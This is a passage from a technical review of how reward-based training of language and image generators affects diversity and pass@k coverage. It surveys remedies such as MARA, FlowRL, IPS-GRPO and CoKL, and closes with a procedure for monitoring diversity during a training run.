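A similar crossover started a dispute about whether reward training teaches a model to solve new problems. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their starting models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics set, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts.

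Averages can cross like this when training raises a model's success rate on some problems and lowers it on others. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 50% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26% | 99.7% |
| After training | 45% | 51% |

For a single problem, pass@k depends only on the success rate p. If training replaces two correct methods with one and p stays the same, pass@k does not change. A fall in pass@k therefore means that p has dropped on some problems, not that correct answers have become less varied.

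Yue and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. A model can reach a right answer by luck, so they read the solutions to GSM8K problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. The starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Programs rarely pass a full set of tests by luck, and the code results showed the same crossover. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's helped slightly but did not close the gap. Six training algorithms gave similar results. Using 32 samples per prompt instead of 8 raised pass@k a little. A KL penalty of weight 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128. Training to imitate a stronger model raised the whole pass@k curve above the starting model's.

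They also made the stronger claim that every reasoning path the trained model uses already exists in the starting model. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. It also gave the trained model's solutions a high probability, but that test covered only two problems. A generator gives almost every sequence some probability, so "exists" can only mean that a path turns up within a practical number of samples. A problem with a success rate of 0.1% per sample has a 23% chance of counting as solved at k = 256.

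### Replies to the claim of a fixed boundary

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes counterarguments that reward training can find new solutions if the tasks are novel and training lasts long enough. According to the survey, training mostly sharpens the choice among existing solutions on tasks where the model already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour on tasks near the limit of its ability. Prakash and Buvanesh's result fits this view, since reward training on a smaller version of a graph puzzle taught their model to solve a larger version that it had never solved.

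Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k falls at large k but argue that the average hides gains. Their argument starts from how much a small rise in p adds to pass@k:

k (1 − p)^(k − 1)

At k = 256, this slope is 256 when p is zero, about 20 when p is 1%, and about 0.0005 when p is 5%. Once a problem has a moderate success rate, further training on it can barely improve pass@256, but can still change what the model does on other problems. Chen and colleagues draw eight samples per problem and treat even one success as a sign that the success rate is already this high.

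That rule is too strict for problems with rare successes. When p = 0.5%, about 4% of groups of eight contain a success and pass@256 is only 72%, so updates on such a problem could still help a great deal.

Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 epochs. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@1 on two hard test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Over the whole run, the share of training problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16% to 64%, so most of the later computation went to problems from which the model had little left to learn.

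Some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but the model stopped solving a larger number that it had previously solved. Chance accounts for part of this change. A problem whose success rate stays at 0.3% has a 25% chance of failing every attempt in one set of 256 samples and succeeding at least once in the next.

In a second experiment, which does not rely on these counts, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems with no success in eight samples. Pass@256 on the hard test sets rose above the starting model's. Updating only on problems with more successes lowered it, and the drop was larger at higher success rates. GRPO would make no update when all eight samples fail. This experiment used rewards of +1 and −1, so the model must have learned from the all-failure problems by making the failed attempts less likely.

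Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, sorted prompts by the starting model's success rate and predicted that the model would tend to lose the ability to solve "boundary" prompts, those with rates between about 0.2% and 10%. Small groups of samples for such a prompt often contain no success and so cause no update. Updates from other prompts keep changing the shared parameters, so the model may lose the rare solution before training has reinforced it.

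In three GRPO runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, the losses appeared on boundary prompts as predicted. Zhou used separate samples to sort the prompts and to measure the starting model's pass@k. Otherwise, prompts that qualified through a lucky success would have seemed to get worse even if nothing had changed.

These findings are compatible. Chen and colleagues identify repeated updates on already solved problems as one source of the damage, and Zhou identifies which problems it affects. Zhou also points out that the exact optimum with a KL penalty would raise the success rate on every prompt the model can solve. The fall in pass@k therefore comes from training on limited samples and is not inherent in the objective. Yue and colleagues' measurements are still good evidence that common training recipes reduce coverage, but they do not show that reward training cannot add coverage. Most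 of the evidence on both sides comes from mathematics and from models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

### Learned rewards for images and opinions

Image generators provide a direct test of learned reward models. They start from random noise and refine the whole picture over many steps, so they are not autoregressive. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained two versions of Stable Diffusion with GRPO, using PickScore and HPSv2, reward models fitted to human preferences. The table shows diversity as measured by DreamSim, a model of visual similarity.

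| Generator and reward | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, PickScore | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| SD 1.5, HPSv2 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, HPSv2 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

GRPO without a KL penalty kept between 51% and 60% of the original diversity. With SD 1.5 and PickScore, the Vendi score fell from 79 to 37 while the average reward rose from 0.27 to 0.59. The KL penalty preserved slightly more diversity in all four comparisons and gave a higher reward in three. Some of the lost diversity was probably unwanted, since the original generators often matched the prompt poorly, but Liu and colleagues do not measure diversity among good images separately.

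For molecules, the evidence is only indirect. Jaques and colleagues' generator shifted towards simple compounds, which hints at less variety, but validity and drug-likeness scores do not measure variety.

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested how training pressure affects the range of views a model expresses. Each question described an everyday decision with two reasonable answers, such as an individualist and a collectivist one, and training always favoured the same side. More training steps made the favoured view more dominant on new questions under SFT, DPO and PPO with a learned reward model. The models also became worse at giving the other side's answer when asked to. For DPO and PPO, a weaker KL penalty made this decline larger at the same number of steps.

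This result agrees with the tilted distribution, unlike the result for summaries. In their PPO experiments, Kirk and colleagues estimated the objective from sampled summaries, while Dierking and colleagues had only two possible answers per question and could calculate the expected reward and the KL penalty exactly. This difference could explain the disagreement. Dierking and colleagues also deliberately used a one-sided training signal, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary chat models, which are trained on a mixture of goals.

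### Too little variety and too much

A falling score is a problem only if the model ends up less varied than it should be. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* therefore compares models with a target population. The measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question match:

C(p) = Σ p(a)²

where the sum runs over the possible answers a. The collision ratio divides the model's value by the population's, so a ratio above 1 means too little variety and a ratio below 1 means too much. If people split evenly between yes and no, their collision probability is 0.5. A model that answers yes 90% of the time has a collision probability of 0.82 and a ratio of 1.64.

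The researchers tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on three large opinion surveys. Before further training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. Supervised fine-tuning on real answers brought all four models to within 10% of the human level on every survey after more than about 3,000 examples. Fine-tuning on small datasets could move a model further from the human level. The model that started closest to it rose to a ratio of 2.22 on one survey before it recovered.

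On programming problems, the comparison used similarity in program structure instead of exact matches. Two of the models wrote more varied programs than people did and two wrote less varied ones, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four ratios towards 1.

A short calculation explains why errors can go in either direction. Let q be the fitted model's distribution, and let b be its average error over repeated fits, so that the average of q is p + b. Then

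E[C(q)] − C(p) = variance of q + Σ b(a)² + 2 Σ p(a) b(a)

The variance and squared error terms always reduce variety. For example, if the true split is 50/50, half the fitted models might give 60/40 and the other half 40/60. The average is right, but each model has a collision probability of 0.52 instead of 0.50. The last term can be negative, for example when a model spreads its answers too evenly, and it can outweigh the other two and increase variety overall.

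A model can match the variety in people's answers without matching the answers themselves. If 70% of people say no and a model says yes 70% of the time, the ratio of the model's variety to people's is 1. A low cross-entropy loss guards against this because a small KL divergence requires the model to give each answer about as often as people do. It also limits the difference in collision probability, which is at most √KL(p ‖ q).

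SFT thus moves a model's diversity towards that of its examples, which fits the contrast between Olmo 3's two SFT datasets. These experiments used no reward, so they do not show whether the diversity would survive later reward training. Increases in diversity are rarer after training with a reward model. The city route generator's entropy did rise in all three cities, but its training also kept the imitation loss.

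### Conditions and outcomes

Most of these studies changed several conditions at once, and they used different scores, so the rows below show what happened under each condition but do not isolate its effect. The results for KL weight contradict each other.

| Condition | Diversity or coverage fell | Diversity or coverage held or rose |
|---|---|---|
| Reward source | Learned rewards: summaries (Kirk and colleagues) and images (Liu and colleagues). Verifiable rewards: pass@k at large k (Yue and colleagues) | Verifiable rewards on a pretrained model: 93% kept, with little gain in accuracy on school mathematics (Karouzos and colleagues) |
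| KL weight | Weaker penalty: one view dominated (Dierking and colleagues). Stronger penalty: less varied summaries (Kirk and colleagues). Small penalty instead of none: lower pass@128 (Yue and colleagues) | Penalty instead of none: slightly more varied images (Liu and colleagues) |
| Training length | Passes 5 to 20: pass@256 down from 75.2% to 70.6% (Chen and colleagues) | Early passes: some unsolved problems became solvable (Chen and colleagues) |
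| Breadth of SFT data | Reasoning traces from two models: 62% lost (Karouzos and colleagues) | More sources: up from 38% to 62% of the original (Karouzos and colleagues). Thousands of human answers: close to human variety (*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*) |
| Number of good answers | Many: 63% lost on stories and 78% on contested values. One usual method: 64% lost on school mathematics at SFT (Karouzos and colleagues) | Many: nearly all variety kept on stories when RL had no story reward (Karouzos and colleagues) |

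## Keeping diversity while raising reward

The variety a generator needs depends on its use. A tool that gives one answer to a question with one right answer needs no variety in its final outputs. A service that shows users 16 candidates, or a laboratory that tests hundreds of molecules, needs good outputs that differ from each other.

A developer can often state the diversity requirement as a number. In the earlier example of a prompt with two correct answers, the reference model gives A a probability of 9%, B 1% and failures 90%. To include B in at least 95% of sets of 16 samples, the generator must give it a probability of about 17%. The KL-penalised optimum gives B at most 10%, so B appears in at most 81% of sets. Even perfect training would miss this requirement, so the developer would have to change the objective. If the requirement were only 81%, a run that stayed closer to its optimum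 would meet it.

The developer should also compute the diversity score on correct outputs alone. If training has not lowered it, there is nothing to repair.

### Raising the reward of rare good outputs

GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards so that all good outputs are equally likely at the optimum. Their method, MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation), looks at the samples in a batch whose reward is at least a threshold τ. The one with the highest reference probability becomes the anchor, z. Every good sample y then gets the reward

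R(z) + β log( π₀(z)/π₀(y) )

and samples below the threshold keep their original reward. In the example, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while B gets 1 + β log 9, or 1.22 at β = 0.1. The bonus exactly offsets B's lower reference probability, so the tilted distribution gives A and B equal shares.

In the simplest test, a 3-billion-parameter model had to write 1 or 2 and earned the same reward for either. With an ordinary penalty, all but one run across a range of β values ended up producing only one of the numbers. Many MARA runs produced both numbers about equally often and were just as successful. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model on creative prompts using a learned reward model.

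| | Training reward | Score from a second reward model | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The number of distinct kinds has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the forward version shows a reasonably clear gain. Neither version recovered the semantic diversity that reward training had removed. On two drug-design tasks, MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than REINVENT, a standard reward-trained molecule generator, but the structural variety of those molecules stayed about the same.

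MARA's bonus scales with the KL coefficient β, so the method does nothing in recipes that omit the KL penalty. At β = 0.01, B's bonus is only 0.022, and training may end long before the two answers are balanced. For long outputs, the bonus can be too large because it depends on the probability of the exact sequence. A correct response that is 100 nats less likely than the anchor gets a bonus of 1 at β = 0.01, as much as it earns for being correct. Longer responses usually have lower probabilities, so the bonus could reward length.

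### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to its reward. Bengio and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021, and researchers have since used it to design molecules. For text, where only one series of tokens leads to each sequence, the condition is Z π(y) = R(y). Training estimates Z for each prompt and minimises

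( log Z + log π(y) − log R(y) )²

Sampling outputs strictly in proportion to their reward works badly when mediocre outputs far outnumber good ones. If 1,000 mediocre outputs score 0.1 each and ten good ones score 1, the good ones together get only 9% of the probability. Versions for large generators therefore sample in proportion to an exponential of the reward.

In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) applied this loss to reasoning models, replacing R(y) with π₀(y) exp(15r), where r is normalised within each group. This target is the tilted distribution with β = 1/15. They prove that the basic loss has the same expected gradient as the reverse KL divergence to its target. Matching this distribution therefore leaves A nine times as likely as B, as ordinary penalised training would at its optimum. In practice, they also divide log-probabilities by response length to prevent exploding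 gradients. This gives the reward more weight in long responses but does not change the ratio between two equally long correct answers.

A 32-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% on six mathematics test sets after training with FlowRL, 43.3% after PPO and 38.3% after GRPO. When a language model rated the diversity of solutions to AIME problems, FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, FlowRL led GRPO by about 3 points on average but was 10 points worse on one of the six test sets. GRPO lowered the larger model's Minerva score from 27.0% to 19.0%, so part of FlowRL's lead over GRPO may be due to a weak baseline.

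*TMPO* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to image generators without estimating Z. It generates 27 images per prompt. Let pᵢ be image i's share of the group's total probability, and qᵢ its share of the group's total exp(kR), where k sets how strongly the target favours high rewards. The advantage is log qᵢ − log pᵢ, which is positive when the model gives the image a smaller share than the target does.

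The table shows results for FLUX.1-dev, trained on the PickScore reward model. Flow-GRPO is a version of GRPO for this type of generator.

| | PickScore | Diversity (mean cosine distance) | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.60 | 0.214 | |
| Flow-GRPO | 24.21 | 0.209 | 109 |
| TMPO | 24.28 | 0.252 | 68 |
| TMPO with 27 separate images | 24.11 | 0.245 | 124 |

The updates are shorter because the images in a group share their early refinement steps. TMPO was slightly less accurate than Flow-GRPO at drawing legible text (93.5% against 94.0%).

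Li and colleagues argue that TMPO's objective penalises the generator for missing kinds of image, as a forward KL divergence would. However, the objective covers only the 27 sampled images, so a kind that the generator no longer produces does not affect the update. Apart from terms that all 27 images share, the advantage is kR − log P, where P is the probability of the image's path from noise. TMPO is therefore close to ordinary reward training with a bonus for unlikely samples. The target contains no reference model, which may be why diversity rose above its starting level.

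### Dividing the reward by frequency

Sinha and colleagues' method, IPS-GRPO (IPS stands for inverse probability scaling), divides each sample's reward by the share of its group that reached the same outcome. The developer decides what counts as the same outcome, such as the same final answer or the same molecule. If a group of eight contains outcome A five times, outcome B once and two failures, the reward for each A is divided by 5/8 and the reward for B by 1/8.

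| | A | B | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of samples | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Original reward per sample | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Original total | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of the group | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Scaled reward per sample | 1.6 | 8 | 0 |
| Scaled total | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Before group normalisation, the two correct answers, A and B, now each have the same total reward, summed over their samples. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward of 2, leaving each A sample with −0.4, the B sample with +6 and each failure with −2. The update makes A less likely even though it is correct, because the method's target is an even split between A and B, and A is already above 50%.

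HypoSpace is a test in which language models try to give as many valid explanations of some data as possible. The full set of valid explanations is known, so Sinha and colleagues could measure the share that each trained model found.

| | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

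FlowRL did worse than GRPO on two of the three tasks, which is unsurprising if its target preserves the reference model's imbalance. IPS-GRPO adds negligible computation, but its results depend on the settings. Its score on the causal task ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% across 15 combinations of group size and ε, the lower limit that Sinha and colleagues place on the estimated share. The table shows the highest of these scores. With groups of eight, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.2, which cuts B's scaled reward from 8 to 5, increased the score from 27.5% to 42.0%. With groups of 32, the same change lowered it from 35.3% to 25.6%.

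The molecule results look even stronger but are harder to trust. On one drug-design task, IPS-GRPO found 1,478 unique molecules above the reward threshold, while REINVENT found one. But when GX-Chen and colleagues ran REINVENT on a task with the same name and threshold, it found 5,433. Sinha and colleagues allowed only 5,000 reward evaluations in the IPS-GRPO comparison, but in GX-Chen and colleagues' runs REINVENT needed 1,427 to find its first 100 such molecules. The smaller budget therefore cannot explain why REINVENT found only one molecule for Sinha and colleagues, who probably set it up badly.

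IPS-GRPO does not help when a developer cannot group outcomes. If all eight stories in a group are different, each has a share of one eighth, so every reward grows by the same factor and normalisation cancels it, leaving exactly GRPO. The same happens on a pass/fail mathematics problem with a single correct answer, unless the developer counts solution methods as separate outcomes. Variety within an outcome can also still disappear. In Sinha and colleagues' grid task, the policy reached both goals but used only a few routes to each. Checker errors also do more harm, because a rare wrong answer that the checker accepts gets the same boost as B.

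### Penalising drift only among correct outputs

An ordinary KL penalty charges the generator for abandoning its errors as well as for abandoning good answers. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes the charge for errors. The method, CoKL, penalises only

KL(π₀⁺ ‖ π⁺)

where the plus sign means that the distribution covers correct outputs alone. At the optimum every output is correct, and A is still nine times as likely as B.

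The paper proves that a penalty on all outputs always leaves some failures at the optimum, though very few with the usual reverse KL penalty. With a starting success rate of 10% and β = 0.1, the optimum succeeds 99.96% of the time under a reverse penalty and 91% under a forward one. CoKL is useful mainly because a developer can make it strong without limiting the success rate. An ordinary penalty weak enough to allow high success barely slows the drift from B to A during training. In a simulation with many correct actions, CoKL runs found more of those actions in 64 samples than runs with entropy bonuses or full KL penalties, at a similar success rate of about 96%.

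For language models, the reference model first answers a set of prompts, and a checker selects the correct responses to store. Each update raises the probability of stored responses and lowers the probability of the generator's new correct responses, with the same total weight on each group. The main experiment trained models on mathematics and then on chat. The table shows results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. For mathematics, 100 is the accuracy before chat training and 0 is the accuracy after chat training without a penalty. For chat, 100 is the score without a penalty.

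| | Mathematics kept | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| Full reverse KL | 26 | 102 |
| Full forward KL | 73 | 98 |
| Imitation of stored correct responses | 73 | 98 |
| CoKL | 75 | 101 |

Most of the benefit comes from imitating stored correct responses, and the correction that distinguishes CoKL adds a few points. With a 4-billion-parameter model, CoKL kept only 46 on the mathematics scale, about the same as the full forward penalty. This experiment measured accuracy, so the only direct evidence on variety comes from the simulation. CoKL also needs a checker and extra samples at each update. It cannot protect answers on prompts where the reference model produced no correct response, and it does not make rare answers more common.

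### Rewarding a set of samples

Pass@k training gives the reward to a set of k samples if at least one of them succeeds. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, derived a formula that averages over every possible set of k from the N samples for a prompt, so the method needs no extra generation. For eight samples and k = 4, a correct sample gets these advantages:

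| Successes out of 8 | GRPO | Pass@4 training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | +1.00 |
| 2 | +1.73 | +0.52 |
| 4 | +1.00 | +0.12 |
| 5 or more | +0.77 or less | 0 |

If five of the eight samples succeed, only three fail, so every set of four contains a success and there is nothing left to improve. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) derives a similar rule from the gradient of pass@k, weighting each correct sample in proportion to the probability that k − 1 others would all fail.

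Pass@k training helps preserve variety among correct answers indirectly, by ending updates on a prompt before one correct answer has displaced another. It does not reward that variety, since two correct answers to the same prompt always get the same advantage.

On a set of logic and arithmetic puzzles, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 12.9% on pass@1 and 21.3% on pass@k with ordinary training, and 17.9% and 29.8% with pass@k training. Adding a stage of ordinary training after pass@k training raised the scores to 30.8% and 40.6%, though part of that gain may come from the extra training. With a 32-billion-parameter model, pass@k training raised pass@k from 56.0% to 57.4% but lowered pass@1 from 45.2% to 44.5%. Chen and colleagues found that a larger k slowed learning because the advantages shrink, and that a higher learning rate made up for this.

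For graded rewards, a set of samples can be given the score of its best sample. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) reports that earlier estimators for this objective can overstate advantages, and proposes one whose expected advantage is zero. With a learned reward model, an objective based on the highest score may also favour samples that the model scores too highly.

A more direct approach is to reward each sample for differing from the rest of its group. Liu and colleagues do this for image generators with DRIFT (unrelated to the DRIFT paper on mixed groups). They give each image a capped bonus for its visual distance from the others. They normalise the reward and the bonus separately before adding them, so that a change in the scale of one does not make it dominate the other. They also generate twice as many images as they need for each prompt, keep a cluster of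 similar ones for the update, and add random noise to the prompt's internal representation during training.

| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore | Reward | DreamSim diversity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.27 | 0.75 | 79 |
| GRPO | 0.59 | 0.38 | 37 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.55 | 0.42 | 44 |
| DRIFT | 0.92 | 0.57 | 45 |

DRIFT has a much higher reward than the KL-penalised run, but the size of its diversity gain depends on the measure. Its bonus uses DreamSim distances, so the Vendi score is better evidence of diversity, and DRIFT's Vendi score is only slightly higher than the KL-penalised run's. DRIFT also needs more compute because it doubles the sampling and calculates distances.

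The diversity bonus changes which policy is best, although Liu and colleagues describe it as potential-based shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. That guarantee requires the potential to be the same for every finished output, but here it equals the image's distance from the others. Liu and colleagues cap the bonus because noisy, low-quality images can also be far from the others. For tasks with a checker, it would be safer to give the bonus only to correct outputs, for the same reason that a brevity reward works better when it depends on correctness.

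### Simpler measures

Of the remedies that need little or no extra compute, stopping earlier has the best evidence. In the 20-epoch mathematics run, stopping after the fifth epoch would have avoided the later fall in pass@256 with almost no loss in pass@1, and saved three-quarters of the training. Removing prompts that the generator already solves should have a similar effect without ending the run.

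Broader SFT data may increase variety before reward training starts. This seems to have happened in Olmo 3's Instruct line, but the gain was lost during DPO and reinforcement learning.

A stronger KL penalty gave mixed results for images and summaries, and no β that GX-Chen and colleagues tried reliably prevented collapse on the 1-or-2 task.

Raising the sampling temperature makes rare correct answers more likely, but also errors. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose training has raised the success rate to 90%, with correct answer A 73 times as likely as correct answer B and the failures spread evenly over 90 wrong answers. If each answer is treated as a single choice, T = 1.5 cuts the ratio of A to B to 17 and raises B from 1.2% to 2.7%, but the success rate falls to 50%. The higher temperature can still help if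 a checker filters the samples. But in experiments by Yue and colleagues, it recovered only a little of the lost pass@k.

Entropy bonuses, which reward uncertain next-token choices during training, did badly in two studies. Chen and colleagues tried three strengths and found that the largest could make the model collapse, while the smaller ones did worse than pass@k training. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that a bonus made GRPO collapse sooner, because it also raised the probability of irrelevant words. Their alternative protects only unlikely tokens that still pass a minimum probability, such as "wait" or "however" where the reasoning could change direction. With this method, training stayed stable for 3,000 steps, and average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 2.7 points above the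 best earlier method.

A developer can reasonably start by stopping training earlier and dropping solved prompts, then measure again. If good answers are still too rare and a program can tell them apart, IPS-GRPO is the most direct remedy. MARA suits short outputs in a run that already uses a KL penalty. Neither method fits long open-ended text well, so a developer may do better there to keep an earlier checkpoint and accept a lower reward.

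### Monitoring a run

Monitoring needs a fixed set of about 200 prompts outside the training data, including many with several good answers. Before training, the developer draws 16 samples per prompt from the reference model, records the success rate, and decides what counts as a different kind of answer. If no program can check the outputs, the independent judge used to detect over-optimisation checks them instead.

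The main measure of variety should be the chance that two correct samples for the same prompt are of different kinds. If m samples are correct and nⱼ of them are of kind j, the estimate is

D = 1 − Σ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / ( m(m − 1) )

For the group with five As and one B, D is 1 − 20/30, or 0.33. Counting the kinds that appear would be misleading, because a generator that succeeds more often produces more correct samples, and a rare kind is more likely to appear among them. D does not have this bias. In the example with A and B, D falls from 0.18 at the start to 0.07 at 50% success and 0.03 at 90%. The average of D should cover only prompts with at least two correct samples at both checks, so that newly solved prompts do not shift it. For stories and other outputs without clear kinds, the average semantic distance between acceptable samples can replace D.

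At every update, the developer should log the average reward, the KL divergence from the reference model, the response length, the next-token entropy and the share of groups with both successes and failures. These metrics take almost no extra compute because they use the training samples. Every 50 updates, the developer should also sample 16 new responses to each fixed prompt to measure the success rate, pass@16 and D. These 3,200 responses add about 6% to the total generated in a run with 1,024 responses per update. If the KL divergence is rising quickly early in the run, the developer should sample the fixed prompts more often during that period.

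With 3,200 samples per check, the difference in success rate between two checks has a standard error of at most 1.25 percentage points. Resampling the prompts gives the standard error for the difference in D. Before the run, the developer should set a minimum for D based on how the model will be used, for example 80% of its starting value.

| Success rate | Variety among correct outputs (D) | What to do |
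|---|---|---|
| Rising | Steady | Continue, since training is removing errors |
| Rising | Falling but above the floor | Continue, and check every 25 updates |
| Flat for two checks | Falling | Stop, and keep the checkpoint from before the fall |
| Any | Below the floor for two checks | Stop, or restart from an earlier checkpoint with a remedy |
| Falling, with next-token entropy rising | Any | Stop, and reduce any entropy or diversity bonus |

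If pass@16 falls while pass@1 rises, that is a separate warning sign, even if D is steady. The developer should then compare success rates prompt by prompt, remove solved prompts from training, and stop if pass@16 falls again at the next check. If accuracy drops suddenly, the developer should stop immediately. Huang and colleagues ended any run whose accuracy dropped by more than 10%.
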